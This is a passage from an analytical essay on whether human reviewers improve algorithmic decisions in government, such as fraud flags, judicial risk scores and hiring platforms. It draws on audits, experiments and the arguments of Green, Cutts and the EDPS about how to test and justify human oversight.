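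Selective adherence could defeat the purpose of review even if the system treats every group alike. Suppose the system wrongly flags 100 claimants from each of two groups, and an official clears 60 from the group she trusts but only 30 from the other. After her review, 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second are still wrongly flagged. She has corrected 45% of the false flags overall, and a report that gave only that figure would make her review look useful and conceal the disparity.

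In the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because civil servants may differ from the public in other ways or may have recognised what the scenario was testing.

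Field studies of prejudice also have mixed results. An analysis of Kentucky cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial disparity further. Another analysis of Kentucky, cited by Green and Chen, found no effect on racial disparities. Allegheny County's tool slightly reduced the difference between the shares of Black and white children whom staff investigated.

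### Why the results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple model to describe how a tool and a judge differ. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded information, such as age and previous convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is the relevant facts missing from the record, which researchers call private information, and ε is noise, such as a defendant's posture or the judge's tiredness.

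A reviewer beats the tool when she gains more from U than she loses through noise and less consistent use of X. In the laboratory, U was almost empty, so participants had little to gain. On the hotline, U included the call itself, which was often the best evidence available. Judges had some private information, but Angelova and her colleagues' results suggest that most couldn't tell it from noise.

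This is encouraging for review in benefit offices, where U can include a bank statement that settles the question, but discouraging for any review in which the official sees only the score and the data behind it.

Workload affects how much of U a reviewer uses. If an official is too rushed to open the bank statement, her review resembles the laboratory task. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely more on automated advice when a task is complex and they are short of time, and less when they expect to be held responsible for the result.

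Whether reviewers catch an error can also depend on its direction. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too low. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. Because reviewers can notice some kinds of error more often than others, a test that plants only one kind can give the wrong impression of how well they perform.

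Finally, researchers may misjudge reviewers because outcomes are visible for only some people. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records. She learns at the hearings that 20 of them have made threats, and jails those 20. Of the 80 she releases, eight (10%) commit a crime. An analyst who has only the records, and so doesn't know about the threats, might assume that 10% of the jailed defendants would have done the same. The analyst would then conclude that the judge was needlessly severe, jailing 20 people to prevent two crimes. If half of the 20 would have offended, she prevented ten.

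Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing judges who received similar cases but released different shares of them. Lenient judges sometimes release people whom a strict judge would jail, so researchers can observe how those people behave. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved. Stevenson and Doleac estimated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool. Their estimate is more tentative because they assumed that jailed offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score.

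A benefit authority that judges its reviewers by successful appeals similarly sees only one of their two kinds of error. If an official upholds a mistaken flag, the claimant may appeal and expose the error. But when an official clears a correct flag, nobody has a reason to complain, and the overpayment continues unnoticed.

### Reviews that nobody can evaluate

Recent field evidence often doesn't show how well human reviewers perform, because organisations didn't keep the necessary records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) is an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which helps jobseekers find work. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, read the profiles it returns and choose whom to shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

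Women's share of hires (49.8%) was close to their share of registered candidates (51.5%), but staff shortlisted women less often than men for some jobs. For jobs that paid between €15,000 and €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men. For full-time jobs, they shortlisted 9.00% of the women and 11.87% of the men. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

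Galdón-Clavell can't say how much of the drop between matching and shortlisting came from the candidates, the platform or the staff. Staff made the final choice at that stage, but the audit had no data on candidates' skills or experience, which might explain some of the drop. The platform also ranked the profiles by a method that its supplier kept secret, and staff may have read only those near the top.

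The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which search terms they used or why they rejected someone. The gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, but the agency can't tell whether its staff had become fairer. It also doesn't systematically learn what happens to candidates after an employer receives the shortlist, so it can't find out which of its staff's choices were mistakes.

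## What makes review effective, and what else is proposed

With better records, an authority could find out whether its reviewers correct more errors than they add. If they don't, it can improve the conditions in which they work or stop treating their review as a safeguard. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is mostly about improving those conditions. According to the paper, reviewers need the means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override the system and intentions that suit the role. The evidence that these conditions make decisions more accurate is uneven.

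### Authority and time

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they could get. The rules allowed advisers to override the result. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that advisers had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

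Reviewers need authority to correct a system, but having authority doesn't ensure that they use it well. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that American judges can already depart from risk scores and mostly do so in harmful ways. Officials may also use their authority for the wrong purpose. In a European Commission study of hiring and lending, described by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

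Even extra paperwork can discourage officials from overriding a system. If an official needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to clear a flagged claim, but only one click to uphold the flag, upholding it takes less time and is easier to defend. Green lists such requirements among practices that agencies already use and researchers still need to evaluate. An agency could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason for either decision.

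The EDPS cites a 2017 aviation paper which notes that time pressure can make automation bias worse, but it doesn't cite a trial that gave officials different amounts of time for each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses. The study recorded their experiences, so it doesn't show whether these methods caught more errors.

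An authority can give reviewers more time for each case without hiring anyone by flagging fewer cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the first model flagged 6,500 and the stricter threshold flagged 1,290. With 1,300 hours of staff time, officials could spend 12 minutes on each of the 6,500 claims or about an hour on each of the 1,290. However, 800 more fraudulent claims would go unflagged under the stricter threshold.

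### Facts about the claimant and facts about the model

Giving reviewers more information about the person has a much better record than explaining to them how the model works. The Allegheny hotline staff, who had information of their own, investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low.

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), 1,263 participants did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm. They could not verify the algorithm's quality without help. An explanation of how it worked helped them recognise its bias, but their performance got worse. In another experiment, cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

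Walter (2023) concludes in *Human Oversight Done Right* that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. An official may know that a model overestimates the income of seasonal workers, but she still needs evidence such as a payslip to find out what a particular fruit picker earned in March.

The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple. But Green cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more after seeing explanations that had nothing to do with how it worked. The results may differ because some explanations make the output easier to check. An official can check "three wage payments from a warehouse in March" against that month's bank statement, but she has nothing to look up if the explanation is "high risk because of household type and claim history".

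Fraud teams may also struggle to explain decisions accurately. In a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, only 6% of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions.

### Training, feedback and a first judgment

The EDPS recommends that reviewers' training include examples of the system's failures. It cites research on industrial process control in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. Green accepts that training helps somewhat, but cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

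Training on known errors could also strengthen fraud examiners' attachment to familiar patterns of fraud if all the examples came from last year's mistakes. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describes examiners' tendencies to gravitate towards such patterns and to rely too much on an AI system's risk score. He regards both as predictable when people decide under pressure, not as personal failings.

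People seem to learn little from practice alone. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. But performance improved when Biermann and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every round. The Florida experiment on predicting reoffending found no benefit from feedback, but its feedback test was very small.

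Walter thinks feedback is most promising when the algorithm, the task, the data and the reviewer stay the same. A benefit authority would also have to find out the correct decisions, which it could do by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims. It could then tell each official how her own decisions compared.

Reviewers can also record a first judgment before they see the system's output. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to do this improved how they worked with algorithms, and the EDPS suggests the method for tasks that aren't urgent. The authority can also compare first and final judgments to see how the output affects its officials' decisions. If an official changes her mind in 50 cases after seeing the score, and a thorough check shows that 20 of the changes corrected a mistake and 30 created one, the authority would do better to hide the score from her.

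Making a judgment first can also leave people reluctant to change their minds. Participants in the Florida experiment made their own prediction first, and then rarely accepted the computer's better advice. If officials receive only flagged claims, they also know what the system concluded before they open the file. The method therefore works best if the authority mixes in unflagged claims, as DWP does with requests for advances.

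### Testing the reviewers

Ugale wants pilots and audits to examine how people use a tool as well as how accurate it is. Even tests of the tools themselves seem uncommon. In the ACFE survey, 75% of respondents considered bias in AI models important when adopting them, but only 18% of their organisations test their models for it. Some organisations that don't test may have no models, since only 25% use AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud.

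An agency can test reviewers by planting errors. The EDPS describes how airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells the screener whether she caught them. A benefit authority could similarly add fictional claims with mistaken flags to its officials' work. If an official catches 35 of 50, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% for her detection rate, so the authority would need many more planted claims to compare her with a colleague. It must also include correct flags, because an official who cleared every claim would catch all 50 errors.

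Planted errors are limited to the kinds somebody has thought of, and they may be easier to notice than real ones. Planting errors often may also make officials more alert than in ordinary work. The test would then overestimate how many real errors they catch.

In a blind second review, another official decides the same case without seeing the first decision. If she doesn't see the system's output either, the agency can measure how much the output influences officials. Suppose officials who see the system's flags stop payments on 40% of a set of claims, and similar officials who don't see them stop 25% of the same payments. The flags probably explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which officials were right.

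Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of mistaken flags and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. But if they miss the same flags because the file they both read is missing a letter, the second review catches no additional mistakes.

Agencies can easily count overrides, but the count doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. An external audit of VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor thinks this raises questions about how independent their judgment was. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 50 are mistaken, and each overrides 50. The first office overrides exactly the mistaken flags, while the second picks 50 at random and gets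 two or three right. Both offices agree with the system 95% of the time, but the first ends with no errors and the second with about 95 errors.

Green objects to official guidance that treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with predictions as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Pressure to disagree more often could increase errors, because people tend to override predictions in the wrong cases.

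To interpret its override rate, an agency has to investigate random samples of both the overrides and the outputs that officials accepted. If 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong, it needs to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The EDPS says that sampling usually finds errors only after they have done harm, and that errors in cases outside the sample may go uncorrected. A general sample can also miss errors that mainly affect a small group, so the agency may have to sample that group separately.

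Successful appeals reveal some wrong decisions at no extra cost, but few people appeal. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused claimants and 1% of the others appeal, and the tribunal always decides correctly, 50 of the 140 appeals succeed. The tribunal has then reversed 36% of the appealed refusals and 0.5% of all refusals, although 10% of all refusals were wrong. If clearer letters lead twice as many wrongly refused people to appeal, both reversal rates rise even though the office has made no more mistakes. An appeal may also succeed because of a document that the reviewer never had.

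### The case against relying on oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because he searched for relevant documents instead of taking a random sample. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion concern American risk tools that were already controversial.

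He argues first that people can't do what these policies expect:

- Rules against solely automated decisions don't apply to most of the disputed tools, because a person already makes the final decision. An agency may also avoid the rules by adding a superficial check. A right to ask for review afterwards helps only people who know about it, and only after the harm.
- Discretion lets people correct a system, but most of the evidence suggests that they override it in the wrong cases or add biases of their own.
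- None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" oversight. They generally expect reviewers to be able to override the system, to understand it, and to consider all relevant information without depending on it. He finds that the power to override and explanations of the system don't reliably improve decisions, and that people rarely achieve the required independence.

The SCHUFA judgment and Britain's new definition of automated decisions have since made it harder to avoid the rules on such decisions by adding a superficial human check. However, courts and legislators have not shown that better-defined reviews produce better decisions.

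Green also relies on a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 and called one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than people, and then asks people to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules make faulty tools look acceptable and shift the blame for errors. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that can't change any has no purpose. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called the result only a "second opinion" for its advisers.

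Green's example of blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green does not excuse the officers, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

He adds that even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust tool acceptable, and that their success would make the tool harder to oppose. This is persuasive when people object to surveillance or to the tool's purpose. If they object only because the tool makes too many mistakes, a review that reliably corrected those mistakes would be a good reason to drop the objection.

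### Evidence and approval before use

Green wants an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, and to get public approval for it. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

The agency must first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is. He puts police use of facial recognition in this category. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is transparent and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness. These tests should be stricter when more is at stake.

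| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with officials, and monitoring after launch. The assessments in existing law don't require such evidence about reviewers. One weakness of his plan is that laboratory experiments leave out the extra information officials can obtain.

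A randomised trial under real conditions would avoid this problem, and The Parliament Magazine's contributor wants the EU to require such trials for high-risk systems. A benefit authority could randomly assign claims to the system alone, to officials who see its output and to officials who don't, then investigate a sample from each group before stopping anyone's payments. The authority would learn whether officials improve on the system's decisions and whether seeing its output improves their own.

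Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments that want to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, and the elected council discusses it in public before deciding. National agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as American agencies already do when they make regulations. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before an authority introduces a system.

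People who approve a system can only judge what they are told about it, and the Robodebt proposal left out averaging. Outsiders may notice problems that an agency doesn't disclose. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups mapped how a Dutch city uses a tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare claims. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as wrongful refusals that people couldn't contest. These were possible failures, and the study did not measure how often they occur.

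An elected council could also approve a tool that mainly burdens an unpopular minority, so public approval can't replace legal rights.

### Whether supervision can rescue an unfit tool

Tatiana Cutts (2023) argues in *Supervising Automated Decisions* that the main safeguard should be "gatekeeping", which means using a tool only if it takes the right considerations into account in the right way. If a tool predicts at least as well as unaided people and distributes its errors at least as fairly, officials should use it consistently and resist the urge to override its predictions. If it does worse, they shouldn't use it. She sees no reason to expect officials to correct a poor tool case by case.

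For predictions of what a person will do, Cutts adds two conditions: the tool may use only the person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could have this consequence. She discusses the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that doctors use to estimate the risk that a patient will misuse painkillers. For women, a history of sexual abuse before adolescence raises the score. The tool's author meant it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to deny or withdraw treatment. Cutts objects that a patient can't avoid a burden that depends on what someone else did to her. On this view, a doctor should not use such a score at all, even with reduced weight.

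This is a strong argument against using improper information. A fraud flag doesn't fit neatly into her categories, though, because it often concerns something the claimant has already done.

The argument against overrides is weaker because it compares average accuracy. Suppose a tool is right about 950 of 1,000 claims and officials without it are right about 900. If the officials never override the tool, 50 results are wrong. But perhaps 20 of those errors occur because the record includes a stranger's wages, which a payslip would reveal. Officials who are less accurate than the tool overall could still reduce its errors to 30 by overriding it only on evidence of this kind. Cutts does allow for judgment when the prediction is only part of a decision. For instance, a court that accepts a DNA match still has to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

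When an algorithm lacks relevant information, Green proposes adding it or no longer using the algorithm. This works for facts that matter in many cases, such as the dates of a job. It works much less well for a one-off event, such as a neighbour's money passing through a claimant's account, because no form has a box for every such event. Green's table doesn't deal with this problem either, because the official doesn't need discretion when the rule is clear but the entry is false.

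Walter uses the Allegheny results to argue that oversight can prevent harm and that the EU should require it to be tested for each high-risk use. He goes too far in listing Green among those who would abandon oversight. Walter and Green both want evidence that reviewers can do the job, and neither would rely on reviewers who fail the test. The main difference is that Green would presume human oversight ineffective, and would not let the agency introduce the system, until the agency proves that the oversight works.
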